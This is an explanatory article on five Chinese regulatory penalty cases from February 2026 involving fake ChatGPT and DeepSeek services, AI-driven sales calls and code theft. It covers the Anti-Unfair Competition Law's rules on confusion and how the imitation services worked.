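# China's February 2026 AI unfair competition cases: fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services, AI sales calls and stolen code

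## The February 2026 announcement and the law behind it

On 6 February 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China's national regulator for competition, advertising and consumer protection, published five cases of unfair competition involving artificial intelligence. City and district regulators had already decided all five, fining four companies and one engineer a total of 657,692.70 yuan (about US$95,000). One company had copied the name and look of ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, and two had copied those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models people can download and run themselves. The fourth company ran software that made automated sales calls for loan brokers. The engineer had copied code from his employer.

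The regulators relied on the April 2019 version of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law (the 2019 law). They also cited SAMR's more detailed rules for online business, the Interim Provisions on Anti-Unfair Competition on the Internet, against the two companies that used DeepSeek's name. The details in the table come from the English translation of the whole notice in National Law Review's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases* (2026).

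| Party | Local bureau | Conduct | Article breached | Fine (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Aolande Information Technology | Chaoyang District, Beijing | Promoted a "DeepSeek Local Deployment Tool" under DeepSeek's name and logo | 2019 law, Art. 6, item 3; Interim Provisions, Art. 7, para. 1, items 3 and 5 | 5,000 |
| Shanghai Shangyun Network Technology | Xuhui District, Shanghai | Sold memberships through a WeChat account called "ChatGPT Online" | 2019 law, Art. 6, item 4 | 62,692.70 |
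| Shanghai Qiaopin Network Information Technology | Shanghai Municipality | Helped loan brokers pose as banks in automated calls | 2019 law, Art. 8, para. 2 | 200,000 |
| Min, an engineer | Hangzhou Municipality | Downloaded 15.88 GB of an employer's files | 2019 law, Art. 9, para. 1, item 1, and para. 2 | 360,000 |
| Hangzhou Boheng Culture Media | Xihu District, Hangzhou | Charged users through a website that imitated DeepSeek's | 2019 law, Art. 6, item 3; Interim Provisions, Art. 7, para. 1, item 3 | 30,000 |

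"Local deployment" means running an AI model on the user's own computer instead of through the developer's website or app. The WeChat account was an official account, a public page that businesses use to publish content and sell services on China's main messaging app.

Two of the companies appear under different English names. The translation in National Law Review uses "Shanghai Entropy Cloud" for the firm that *Riding the Coattails of ChatGPT?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Kangxin Partners, calls "Shanghai Shangyun". The account, bureau and fine are the same in both, with the fine matching to a tenth of a yuan. *Shang* means "entropy" and *yun* means "cloud" in Chinese, so the first name is a translation and the second a transliteration. Press reports mostly used the transliteration, including SIA's *China fines firms for fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services*, a repost of a South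 China Morning Post story. The "Beijing Orland" in Kangxin Partners' *AI "Free-Riding" Hits a Dead End* (2026) is Beijing Aolande, as the bureau, software and amount of 5,000 yuan all match.

### Local bureaus decide, SAMR publishes

A city or district market supervision bureau imposed each fine, though English-language reports often suggested otherwise. *China cracks down on AI imposters as DeepSeek, ChatGPT copycats proliferate* (Li, 2026), a same-day story for the regulatory news service MLex, credited the fines to SAMR itself, as did Digital Watch's *Fake DeepSeek and ChatGPT services draw penalties in China*. SAMR's own account, the better authority on this point, attributes every case to a local bureau, three at district level and two at city level.

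It also fits the usual division of labour between SAMR (国家市场监督管理总局) and local bureaus. Under Article 4 of the 2019 law, market regulators at county level and above can investigate unfair competition and act on it (Chinese text in Wei, 2025, *Anti–Unfair Competition Law (Revision)*). For online cases, Article 3 of SAMR's Interim Provisions (*网络反不正当竞争暂行规定*, 2024) says that SAMR supervises and guides the work across the country and organises investigations of cases with major nationwide impact, which leaves the rest to local bureaus. Under SAMR's rules on trade secret protection (*商业秘密保护规定*, 2026), in force since June 2026, cases about technical secrets generally belong to bureaus at city level or above. Min's case had gone to a city bureau before those rules existed.

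In February, SAMR selected and published the five cases as "typical cases", which are decided cases that a Chinese authority releases as guidance and warning. Chinese courts also publish typical cases. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) explains the practice as a way to get courts to apply the same rules consistently in a country where earlier judgments don't bind later courts as they do under common law. Typical cases aren't binding either, so a bureau in another city that finds a fake DeepSeek website still has to work from the statute, though it now knows how SAMR would like the statute read. SAMR attached a short commentary to each case and said it aimed to guide businesses to operate lawfully and keep the AI industry's development healthy. Li placed the release within Beijing's effort to spread the use of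 AI through the economy while tightening its governance.

The five February cases are a tiny selection. *2025年我国查处各类不正当竞争案件1.47万件*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua (李 and 赵, 2026), gives SAMR's count for 2025 as about 14,700 unfair competition cases of every kind, 1,932 of them online, with 615 million yuan in fines and confiscations. The figures don't show how many cases involved AI. The February cases therefore show what SAMR wanted businesses to notice, but very little about how common such conduct is or how often bureaus catch it.

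### What an administrative penalty is

All five decisions were administrative penalties, which a government body can impose without first going to court. Under the 2019 law, investigators with written approval from the head of the bureau may enter business premises, question people and copy contracts and accounts. They may also seize property and look into bank accounts with written approval from the head of a bureau at city level or above. If the bureau finds a breach, it orders the party to stop and may impose a fine. Depending on the breach, it can also confiscate goods or unlawful gains, and in serious cases of confusion or false advertising it can revoke a business licence. The penalty then goes on the party's public credit record. Under Article 29, a party that disagrees can ask for an administrative review or sue the bureau.

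SAMR's notice mentions only two measures in each of the five cases, an order to stop and a fine.

In a civil case, the injured business sues under Article 17 and has to make its case to a court. If it wins, the court can award damages based on its loss or the other side's profit. If neither figure can be established in a confusion or trade secret case, the court may set an amount of up to 5 million yuan. Damages go to the claimant, while administrative fines go to the state, so OpenAI and DeepSeek received nothing from the fines on their imitators, though they can still sue. A criminal conviction requires a prosecution in a criminal court and can lead to prison. Article 42 of the Interim Provisions requires bureaus to hand suspected crimes to the police, but SAMR mentions no such transfer in any of the five cases.

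The same act can lead to all three kinds of liability. If the wrongdoer cannot pay everything owed, Article 27 of the 2019 law requires civil damages to be paid first.

### Confusion, false advertising and trade secrets

The Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers business conduct ranging from commercial bribery to rigged prize draws. Article 2 defines unfair competition as conduct by a business that breaches the law, disrupts the order of market competition and harms other businesses or consumers. An individual who sells goods or services counts as a business under this definition. The 2019 text has no provisions specific to AI, and the bureaus in these cases relied on only three of its prohibitions.

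Article 6 deals with confusion, which means making people believe that goods or services come from someone else or have a particular connection with someone else. It has four items:

1. the names, packaging and decoration of goods
2. the names of companies, organisations and people
3. domain names, website names and web pages
4. any other conduct likely to cause the same mistake

The first three items protect only signs "with a certain influence", meaning names, logos or designs well known enough to be protected without being registered as trademarks. The two bureaus that dealt with DeepSeek imitators applied item 3 to websites. The Xuhui bureau applied item 4 to a WeChat account, which is not on any of the specific lists.

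In all three cases, the bureaus cited articles on confusion, but the headings in the English translation obscure this. They describe Aolande and Boheng as using the internet "to spread misinformation" and Shangyun as using it "to commit fraud". Fraud is a much more serious accusation in Chinese law, and none of these decisions is based on it.

Article 8 covers false advertising. Its first paragraph prohibits a business from misleading consumers about its own goods or services, including their quality, sales and honours. The second prohibits helping another business to do so. The Shanghai bureau found that Qiaopin had breached this second paragraph, because it supplied the calling software while the brokers did the selling.

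Qiaopin's penalty was probably imposed under Article 20 of the 2019 law, which sets the fines for false advertising and whose first paragraph fits the penalty exactly. The translation and Kangxin Partners' *AI Empowerment or Accomplice to Fraud?* (2026) both cite Article 30 instead, and the translation specifies paragraph 1. But Article 30 is about officials who abuse their powers or leak secrets, and it has only one paragraph. Twenty (二十) and thirty (三十) differ by a single stroke in Chinese, so somebody probably miscopied or misread the number.

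Article 9 protects trade secrets, meaning technical, business or other commercial information that the public does not know, that has commercial value and that its holder has taken measures to keep confidential. Item 1 of its first paragraph prohibits obtaining such information by theft, bribery, fraud, coercion, electronic intrusion or other improper means. The second paragraph extends the prohibition to people who are not in business, and the Hangzhou bureau cited it to fine an employee.

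The Interim Provisions, which SAMR issued on 6 May 2024, add detail for the internet. They took effect on 1 September that year. Article 7 extends the rule on confusion to the page designs, names and icons of apps, online shops, mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one) and official accounts. It also covers the production and sale of goods likely to mislead people about their origin. Only the Chaoyang bureau cited this item, in its decision against Aolande. Article 33 refers to Article 18 of the 2019 law for the fine, so both DeepSeek decisions cite the two texts together.

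### Why the 2019 law governed all five cases

The 2019 law had already been replaced when SAMR published the cases. China's legislature first passed the Anti-Unfair Competition Law in 1993 and rewrote it in 2017, with effect from 1 January 2018. Amendments in April 2019 mainly strengthened trade secret protection. The legislature revised the law again on 27 June 2025, and that version, the 2025 law, has been in force since 15 October 2025.

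The 2025 law keeps all three prohibitions but renumbers them, with confusion now in Article 7, false advertising in Article 9 and trade secrets in Article 10. It explicitly covers the names of social media accounts and the names and icons of apps, among other things that bureaus previously had to reach through the Interim Provisions or the catch-all item. Using another company's name as a search keyword now counts as confusion if it misleads people about where goods come from, and helping someone else to cause confusion is a breach in its own right. The 2024 text of the Interim Provisions refers to Article 18 for the fine, but the fines for confusion are now in Article 23, and Article 18 of the 2025 law lets regulators summon a company's managers for a talk.

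The 2025 law has no transitional clause for earlier conduct, so the general rule in Article 37 of the Administrative Penalty Law, which governs fines by Chinese government bodies, applies. A bureau uses the law in force when the act took place, unless the law in force when it decides is newer and either is more lenient or no longer treats the act as unlawful. The date of each act therefore matters, but the published record dates some acts more clearly than others.

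Shangyun's conduct ran from 5 December 2022 to 6 February 2023, according to the law firm Kangxin Partners, and so ended exactly three years before SAMR's announcement. If those dates are right, the conduct predated the 2025 law. It also predated the Interim Provisions, which is probably why the Xuhui bureau did not cite their express rule on official accounts. SAMR dates Min's download to 21 August 2024, almost fourteen months before the 2025 law took effect.

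SAMR gives only an approximate period for the DeepSeek cases. Its comments on Boheng describe a wave of counterfeit DeepSeek websites and mini-programs in early 2025, when the Interim Provisions were in force but the 2025 law had not yet taken effect. The articles cited against Boheng and Aolande are consistent with that period, though SAMR does not date Aolande's conduct.

Neither SAMR nor the law firm says when Qiaopin's conduct took place, so the main evidence that it came before 15 October 2025 is that the Shanghai bureau applied the 2019 law. This is also the only case where the exception for a more lenient law might have mattered, because the 2025 law dropped the minimum fine for false advertising. If the bureau had decided the case after that date, Qiaopin could have argued for the 2025 law, so the simpler explanation for the use of the 2019 law is that the bureau decided earlier.

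The 2019 law will continue to apply for some time to conduct that predates the 2025 law. China IP Law Update's *China’s SAMR Finds That AI Prompts and Related Materials Can Be Protected* (2026) reports that SAMR published six trade secret cases under the 2019 law on 20 August 2026, ten months after the 2025 law replaced it.

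## How the fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services worked

Shangyun sold conversations with an AI model inside WeChat. Aolande and Boheng offered tools for running DeepSeek on a customer's own computer. The table shows each step a customer went through in each case.

| | Shangyun | Aolande | Boheng |
|---|---|---|---|
| How customers arrived | A WeChat account named "ChatGPT Online" | Paid placement in search results | Not published |
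| What they saw | A picture much like OpenAI's logo and the words "Chinese version of ChatGPT" | DeepSeek's name and official logo in several places on a web page | A website with wording, icons and page design much like DeepSeek's |
| What they paid for | A set number of conversations, or a year without limits | Not published | Use of "DeepSeek Local Deployment", price not published |
| What they received | Answers from an OpenAI model | Not published | Not published |

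The bureaus' full penalty decisions do not seem to be available online. SAMR's summaries, as translated in National Law Review, leave out prices, sales and the number of buyers in all three cases. News stories from February 2023 give the prices for Shangyun's account. For Aolande and Boheng, the wider trade in DeepSeek installers is the best guide to what customers probably got.

### The "ChatGPT Online" account

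OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By Kangxin Partners' dates, Shangyun's imitation began five days later.

SAMR does not describe how customers found the account, but many probably searched for ChatGPT inside WeChat. A search there turned up more than a dozen accounts with similar offers, according to Sixth Tone's *In China, Copycats are Trying to Cash in on ChatGPT Hype* (2023). Shangyun named its account "ChatGPT Online", gave it a profile picture very close to OpenAI's logo and described it as the Chinese version of ChatGPT. Nothing in SAMR's summary suggests that Shangyun named its supplier there or explained that OpenAI had no part in running the account.

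New users could try the service before paying. Wu, in *ChatGPT knock-offs sweet talk China's questioners*, reported that the account gave them four free conversations and then offered these packages:

- 10 yuan for 20 conversations over three months
- another 90 yuan for 1,300 conversations over six months
- 1,000 yuan for a year of unlimited use

Lv and Ge (2023) reported in *Chinese Firms Tap ChatGPT's Popularity With Copycat Versions*, a story for the business news service Yicai, that Shangyun's yearly package cost 999.99 yuan (US$147). That was less than a year of the paid version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had just announced at US$20 a month. But the obvious comparison for most customers was OpenAI's free version, which people in mainland China had trouble accessing.

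According to Kangxin, the conduct ended on 6 February, but Lv and Ge's story of 10 February described the packages as still on sale. The reporters may have looked at the account a few days earlier, or Shangyun may have changed the logo or description and kept selling. SAMR does not explain what ended the conduct.

### How a company resells an AI model's answers

Shangyun had no model of its own. It used OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets developers' software send requests to OpenAI's models and receive answers. OpenAI charges developers by the amount of text the models handle.

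SAMR gives no technical details beyond the use of the API, but a chat service of this kind generally works as follows:

1. The operator opens a developer account with OpenAI and receives a secret key, which identifies the account that OpenAI should bill.
2. A customer types a question into the WeChat account, and WeChat forwards it to the operator's server.
3. The server checks whether the customer has any free or paid conversations left. If not, it replies with a request for payment.
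4. If the customer has credit, the server sends the question to OpenAI together with the key and the name of a model. It usually adds the earlier messages too, because the model would otherwise treat each question as the start of a new conversation.
5. OpenAI runs the model, sends the answer to the operator's server and charges the operator.
6. The server passes the answer to WeChat, where it appears as a message from the account.

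Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【錯誤】網傳「ChatGPT VIP試用服務,月付199打賞訂閱」?* (2023) describes a similar service that fact-checkers found in March 2023 in a group on the messaging app LINE. After asking 15 questions in a day, a tester received a demand for payment. The advertised price was 199 Taiwan dollars a month. A computer scientist who advised the fact-checkers concluded that the service sent each question to OpenAI's server and posted the answer in the group.

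The operator of such a service handles the foreign account and payment for customers, and puts the chat in an app that people already use. But the operator can read every question. Security experts told the Taiwanese fact-checkers that users should not give such a service their names, workplaces or financial details.

OpenAI charges for every answer, so a member who paid once for unlimited use and asked enough questions could have cost Shangyun more than the membership fee. Nobody has published what Shangyun paid OpenAI or how much profit it made.

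OpenAI did not officially support its API in mainland China. However, it only began blocking access from there on 9 July 2024, according to Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*. This helps explain how a Shanghai company could build a business on the API in December 2022.

### An OpenAI model, but not ChatGPT

SAMR found that the answers from Shangyun's service came from an OpenAI model, but the account falsely appeared to be connected with OpenAI. Many press reports called the service fake, and Digital Watch called it fraudulent. Both words wrongly suggest that customers paid for ChatGPT and got answers from an unrelated program.

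Three years earlier, a Shangyun employee had given Beijing Daily a similar explanation. Lv and Ge reported the employee as saying that some copycats delivered real ChatGPT answers by linking to OpenAI's interface. But Wu wrote that the answers from such replicas did not come from the real ChatGPT.

These accounts are more compatible than they seem. ChatGPT is a finished product, with its own website and a model that OpenAI trained for conversation. Developers could pay to use other OpenAI models in the winter of 2022–23, but OpenAI did not add ChatGPT's model to its API until March 2023, after Shangyun's conduct had ended. Chen Lijiulie, who ran a Chinese community of ChatGPT users, told Sixth Tone that the copycats used either GPT-3 (ChatGPT's predecessor) or unrelated Chinese chatbots. Shangyun's customers therefore probably got answers from a model closely related to ChatGPT's. This fits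 SAMR's description of the service as similar to ChatGPT but not the ChatGPT product itself.

The exact model mattered little to the bureau's case. Kangxin points out that the legal problem was how Shangyun promoted the service, not its use of the API. The company could have sold the same answers under its own brand name and told customers where they came from.

### The WeChat copycats of early 2023

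Wu wrote that "scores" of imitations, including accounts called "ChatGPT Blue" and "ChatAI App", had begun to appear on WeChat only the week before. If Kangxin's dates are right, Shangyun had started about two months before most of them.

They were filling a gap that OpenAI had left. OpenAI had neither launched ChatGPT in China nor authorised a Chinese company to run it, Chen told Sixth Tone. Registration required a phone number from outside mainland China, so some people bought foreign SIM cards, as Wang reported in *ChatGPT Gold Rush* (2023). The Chinese authorities also blocked the site, which users got around with virtual private networks (VPNs) that route a connection through another country. Sellers on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu offered accounts or single questions for 1 to 10 yuan. Shangyun charged less than that. Its smallest package worked out at half a yuan per conversation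 and its middle one at less than a tenth of a yuan.

Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Communist Party 'Bans ChatGPT'... Concerns Over Criticism Like "Lifelong Rule"* cites a Nikkei story based on anonymous industry sources. According to that story, the authorities told WeChat's owner, Tencent, and the payments company Ant Group to prevent the use of ChatGPT services on their platforms, and Tencent blocked access on WeChat on 12 December 2022. If so, "ChatGPT Online" kept running on WeChat for eight weeks after the block. Blocking a foreign website would not by itself have stopped Shangyun, because its customers sent their questions to an ordinary WeChat account and Shangyun's server connected to OpenAI.

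The quality of the copycats varied widely. One chatbot that Sixth Tone tried answered the question "Who is your father?" with "My father is John Smith", while ChatGPT recognised it as a trick question. Lv and Ge reported that Beijing Daily took long delays and wrong version information as signs that some accounts were using other AI systems. Customers would have struggled to tell these services apart before paying because their names and promises were so alike.

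Tencent acted against some of the copycats. An individual ran an account called "ChatGPT Portal", which charged 66 yuan a month for up to 1,200 questions. Tencent's WeChat blocked it on 10 February 2023 after users accused it of "malicious fraud", according to Sixth Tone. The online marketplace Taobao also removed advertisements from merchants who had earned thousands of yuan by helping people register for ChatGPT. Chu Jiang, a lawyer, said at the time that running a copycat could be anything from unfair competition to a crime.

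### The 2024 penalties for unauthorised access

In 2024, Chinese regulators also penalised people for offering ChatGPT on the mainland, but for a different reason. Feng reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and local authorities punished several website operators in the first half of that year. The CAC's Chongqing branch named one of them as Nanchuan District Rongcheng Network Technology Studio, which ran more than ten websites and had provided ChatGPT services without a safety assessment. The branch summoned the studio's representatives and ordered them to cut off access immediately.

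The studio had broken China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023 and require providers to have their services screened and registered before opening them to the public. Chongqing regulators have also used those rules and the Cybersecurity Law against four AI providers, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*.

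A website that openly advertises itself as an independent gateway to ChatGPT misleads nobody, but it still needs approval under these rules. A company with an approved chatbot could still be penalised for causing confusion if it put OpenAI's logo on the product. The Xuhui bureau penalised Shangyun only for confusion. It could hardly have applied the generative AI rules, because the CAC did not publish even a draft of them until April 2023, two months after the conduct ended.

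### What running DeepSeek locally involves

The market was different in the two DeepSeek cases because people in China could use DeepSeek's own chatbot for free, without a foreign phone number or a VPN. They could also download its models.

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it answers a question. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's weights to itself, so Shangyun could only pass questions along. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, the model that made it famous in early 2025. According to Sixth Tone's *China's Small Vendors Try to Strike It Rich on DeepSeek*, its licence lets people use its models for any lawful purpose, including business, without asking permission. Selling a service based on DeepSeek was therefore legitimate in itself. One influencer sold fortune readings written with DeepSeek for 888 to 2,888 yuan a session and openly described the business as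 making money from an information gap.

To deploy a model locally, the user first installs a free program that can run AI models. Tencent's *Local deployment of DeepSeek carries risks!* (2026) mentions Ollama and LM Studio as common choices. With Ollama, the user types a command that downloads the weights and starts the model. Many people then add a program such as Open WebUI or Chatbox, which provides a chat window like the one on DeepSeek's website. The model runs on the user's own computer, preferably on its graphics card, so the questions do not have to leave the machine.

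Choosing a version is the difficult part. The full R1 model is far too large for an ordinary computer, so most home users need a distilled version, a smaller model trained to imitate the large one. They may also use a quantised version, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. *DeepSeek 私有化部署和一体机* (2025), a lecture by Han, Wang and colleagues, whose team has links to Peking University, covered these choices, the hardware each one needs and ways to fix common download problems. The lecture was meant partly for ordinary users, so its contents give a fair idea of where a beginner could get stuck.

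Sixth Tone noted that the local versions of DeepSeek on sale were typically smaller and less effective than the full model, so someone who paid for one could end up with a weaker model than the one on DeepSeek's free website. Tencent's Zhuque Lab also found that popular local deployment tools commonly had weaknesses that could let attackers steal data or use the owner's computing power if the tools were set up badly.

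### Why people paid for something free

One reason was that DeepSeek's own service had become unreliable. Its sudden popularity overloaded the servers and slowed answers, so sellers could promise a faster version that ran at home. Local deployment also let businesses keep the model on an internal network.

Many buyers did not know that the software was free. A seller on Xianyu charged 39 yuan for an installation package that anyone could download from DeepSeek's website, and told the news outlet The Paper that the profit came from "information asymmetry". SAMR similarly accused Aolande of exploiting "user information barriers". DeepSeek had become famous even among people with no particular interest in technology, who were the least likely to know where to find the original files.

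The market was confusing for buyers, and prices varied widely. Xuancheng Public Security Bureau's *第一波用DeepSeek"搞钱"的人出现了！紧急提醒* (2025), a warning from police in Anhui province that appears to reproduce a news report, describes offers for DeepSeek access and local deployment from 0.01 yuan to 100,000 yuan. Some of the price difference reflected real differences in what was sold. A merchant who asked 50,000 yuan said the price included a computer, because ordinary machines could not run the full model. Cheap packages usually contained distilled versions. But buyers could rarely tell this from the descriptions, and the report suggests that some sellers offered local deployment mainly to sell hardware.

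Many of these offers found buyers. Sixth Tone reported that Yicai journalists saw local versions on sale for between a few yuan and a few dozen yuan, and that the most popular had passed 1,000 downloads. More than 900 people had bought one collection of tutorials, although many of its files were general AI guides or copies of free articles. One DeepSeek community charged members 61 yuan each and took in more than 180,000 yuan in about a month, according to the Xuancheng Public Security Bureau.

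Bao Ran, an internet expert quoted in the police notice, saw no reason to pay for lessons on logging in to DeepSeek or writing questions for it, but thought a proper guide to running it locally could be valuable. A technician can fairly charge for the time and knowledge needed to install free software, but customers cannot judge the offer properly if they believe the seller is DeepSeek or one of its partners.

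To clear up some of the confusion, DeepSeek published a list of its official social media accounts on 6 February 2025 and warned that any paid group claiming to be officially connected with it was fraudulent.

### Aolande's search placement and Boheng's copied pages

Aolande used paid search placement, which means it paid a search engine to show its link prominently when people searched for certain words. SAMR says the company did this to take advantage of DeepSeek's fame, but does not name the search engine or the words. Someone looking for DeepSeek could have clicked on the advertisement and arrived at a page about a "DeepSeek Local Deployment Tool", with the official DeepSeek logo in several places. The logo would have seemed to confirm that they were in the right place.

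SAMR says that neither Aolande nor the software's developer had any connection with DeepSeek, which suggests that Aolande promoted software somebody else wrote. SAMR does not identify the developer or describe what the software did. It may have been an installer that fetched Ollama and a distilled model, since such packages were common, but that is a guess. SAMR also accuses Aolande of making "illicit profits" but does not say whether the money came from downloads, commissions or something else.

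Boheng built a website called "DeepSeek Local Deployment" that used the same wording as DeepSeek's official site, with very similar icons and overall page design. Such imitation takes little work, because a website sends its text, images and layout to every visitor's browser, where anyone can copy them. In its commentary, SAMR says the site was simple and quick to build and could attract many users in a short time, but it does not say how many people used it or whether Boheng also paid for advertising.

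Aolande's page carried DeepSeek's name and logo, so visitors could have taken the company for an official distributor, while Boheng's visitors may have thought they were on DeepSeek's own website. On the published facts, Boheng's site was the more thorough imitation, and SAMR is also clearer that Boheng's users paid. The phrase "DeepSeek Local Deployment Tool" appears in both cases, but it is an obvious name for such a product, and nothing published links the two companies.

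### How common DeepSeek imitations were

Security researchers noticed the imitations within weeks. One of them, Dominic Alvieri, had seen well over 50 active fake DeepSeek websites and more than a thousand suspicious domain names, according to SecurityWeek's *Fake DeepSeek Sites Used for Credential Phishing, Crypto Theft, Scams*. Another SecurityWeek article put the number of lookalike sites at around 2,600 between 1 December 2024 and 3 February 2025. XLab, a laboratory of the Chinese security company Qi An Xin, counted more than 2,000 domains in a report described in the Xuancheng police notice. XLab said that fake domains for a single brand usually number in the tens or, at most, the hundreds. By March 2025, the press was reporting 3,000 phishing sites within two months, according to the OECD's *Surge in Phishing Scams Exploiting DeepSeek AI Tool*, an AI-generated summary of news reports.

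These counts probably overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. They are also a poor measure of how many people the sites reached, because some buyers register domains hoping to resell them. XLab found that most of the domains had hardly any visitors and that only three had more than 50 sources of traffic. About 60% of the domains led to servers in the United States, though this does not show where the owners or their targets were.

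ChatGPT had attracted similar attention two years earlier. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recorded a 910% rise in monthly registrations of ChatGPT-related domains between November 2022 and early April 2023.

Many of the fakes the researchers tracked were more dangerous than an overpriced installer. Some fake DeepSeek sites were phishing sites, which imitate a login page to steal passwords. Others tried to empty visitors' cryptocurrency wallets or offered shares in DeepSeek that did not exist. In April 2025, Xi'an Jiaotong University's *"DeepSeek"仿冒 AI 工具传播木马病毒紧急风险通告* (2025) passed on a warning from a national virus analysis platform about a fake DeepSeek app for Android phones. The app asked users to install an "update", which stole their private data. Criminals had also made fake installers for Windows and Mac, although DeepSeek had not released a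 program for either system.

SAMR accused Aolande and Boheng of posing as DeepSeek or as a business connected with it, not of anything like this. Some of the sites in the security reports were more like Boheng's. XLab also found imitators that tricked people into paying subscription fees, and one headline in the OECD's collection mentions a "permanent membership" for 198 yuan. But the researchers' totals count these together with phishing sites, malware and unused domains, and nobody seems to have published a separate count of the sites that charged for access to DeepSeek.

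## When using an AI company's name or design becomes unlawful confusion

Chinese law forbids unauthorized uses of a company's name that cause confusion, not all unauthorized uses. A business that installs DeepSeek's models for customers, for example, has to mention DeepSeek somewhere. Under Article 6 of the *Anti-Unfair Competition Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), a business must not use someone else's sign so that people think its product is "the goods of another business entity or has a certain connection with another entity" (National People's Congress, English text).

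### The four elements of confusion

A bureau has to establish four things:

1. Another business has a sign with a certain influence.
2. The accused party used it without permission.
3. The sign it used was the same or similar.
4. People were likely to form a false belief about where the product came from or who was connected with it.

The Supreme People's Court's 2022 interpretation, which guides judges in civil cases, defines "a certain influence", a phrase the law leaves undefined. Under Article 4 of the interpretation, a sign needs some market recognition and distinctive features that let buyers identify whose product it is. Judges consider how well the relevant public in China knows the sign, how long and how widely the product has been sold and promoted, and what protection the sign already has. None of these factors has a fixed minimum. The bureaus are not courts, and SAMR's summaries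 do not cite the interpretation, but the bureaus had to apply the same phrase from the law.

Access to a company's technology does not include permission to use its name. Shangyun, which ran "ChatGPT Online", used OpenAI's model through the API. As Kangxin Partners explain, paying for an API lets a developer send data through it but gives no right to use OpenAI's trademarks or claim its endorsement. The same reasoning applies to DeepSeek's open licence, which covers use of the model.

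Item 1 of Article 6 covers signs "identical or similar" to the name or packaging of another business's goods. Item 3 mentions only the use of another's domain name, website name or web page, so someone who changed a few details of a copied page could argue that it did not apply. Article 11 of the court's interpretation extends item 3 to similar signs, according to *Twenty Q&As of the New Anti-Unfair Competition Interpretations* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Article 7 of the Interim Provisions, which bureaus apply, uses the words "identical or similar" for both websites and apps.

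Confusion includes the false belief that DeepSeek licensed, sponsored or endorsed the software, even if customers don't think DeepSeek wrote it. Each of these counts as a "connection", according to CMS's *Overview of the Judicial Interpretations on Relevant Issues* (2022), a law firm's summary. No one has to produce a customer who made the mistake. AFD China's *Regulations On Keyword Setting For Commercial Identifiers* (2025), an article by an intellectual property firm, explains that courts in keyword cases ask whether confusion is likely. They weigh the sign's fame and distinctiveness, how similar the two signs are, and the intent of the person using the sign. Courts find confusion more readily when the imitation was deliberate, while honest ignorance of the other sign counts against such a finding.

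### The test applied to the three cases

| Element | Shangyun | Aolande | Boheng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential sign | ChatGPT's name and OpenAI's logo | DeepSeek's name and logo | The wording, icons and design of DeepSeek's website |
| Permission | API access only | No connection with DeepSeek | No authorisation |
| Similarity | "ChatGPT" plus "Online", with a very similar logo | Same name and logo | Same wording, with very similar icons and page design |
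| Likely false belief | The account was ChatGPT's Chinese version | DeepSeek made or authorised the tool | The site had a specific connection with DeepSeek |

Boheng's case is the most straightforward. According to SAMR's notice, as translated by China IP Law Update, users wrongly believed the company had a specific connection with DeepSeek's official site. Boheng also imitated the whole page, so little on the screen could show visitors their mistake.

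SAMR is less explicit about what Aolande's visitors believed. In its summary, it stresses that the company had no connection with DeepSeek and was "free-riding" on the name to attract traffic. But benefiting from another company's fame is not one of the four elements. A repair shop, for example, benefits from the fame of the brands it repairs without confusing anyone. The finding against Aolande therefore depends on the official logo, which appeared in several places beside the name. Kangxin Partners argue that consumers would have assumed an authorised partnership, which is the step missing from SAMR's summary.

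Shangyun did use an OpenAI model, so part of its message was true, but the words "Chinese version of ChatGPT" implied that OpenAI had made or licensed an edition for China. SAMR also noted that the company knew ChatGPT's standing in the industry, which is evidence of intent.

### Why the ChatGPT case used the catch-all rule

The Xuhui bureau used the catch-all item 4 against Shangyun, while the bureaus in the DeepSeek cases used item 3 and the Interim Provisions. They probably differed because the Interim Provisions came too late to apply to Shangyun and the 2019 law did not list the names or icons of social media accounts.

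The dates support the first reason. According to Kangxin, Shangyun stopped almost 19 months before the Interim Provisions took effect, and Lv and Ge's February 2023 news story independently places the account in the same period.

The second reason is sound but incomplete. In the Chinese text that Wei reproduces, the list in item 3 ends with 等 ("etc."), so the bureau could have treated the account as something like a web page. Kangxin similarly argues that an account's icon does the same job as packaging or a web page. The bureau could also have used item 1, which protects the names of goods, because the law counts services as goods and ChatGPT is the name of a service.

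Item 4 was probably the safest choice for a bureau whose decision judges might review. Since March 2022, Article 13 of the court's interpretation had directed judges to item 4 when an influential sign did not fit the first three items. Gu and colleagues give the names of social media accounts as an example of such a sign.

The Interim Provisions would have given the Xuhui bureau a more specific rule. Item 2 of Article 7, which prohibits using someone else's product name to identify an online business, looks like a better fit than item 3, which mentions official accounts. Item 3 protects the "page design, name, icon, shape, etc." of another business's apps, mini-programs and accounts, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Interim Provisions on Anti-Unfair Competition*, but Shangyun was imitating a chatbot, not another WeChat account.

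Boheng copied a web page, which item 3 of the 2019 law specifically lists. Aolande's conduct fits less closely because it put DeepSeek's name and logo on its own page. But DeepSeek is also the name of a website and an app, so item 3 of both texts covers the name. The Chaoyang bureau also cited item 5 of the Interim Provisions, on making or selling misleading goods, perhaps because Aolande was promoting software as well as running a page.

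Article 18 of the 2019 law sets the same range of fines for every kind of confusion, so the choice of item did not affect that range.

### How a service not offered in China can have influence there

The Xuhui bureau protected the ChatGPT name even though OpenAI had not launched the service in mainland China. The court's interpretation helps explain why, since it treats sales as only one factor and does not require the owner to have made them in China. Judges must still consider how well the relevant public in China recognizes the name, so fame in the United States is not enough.

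Plenty of other evidence, including the trade in foreign SIM cards and the many imitations on WeChat, indicated that people in China knew of ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23.

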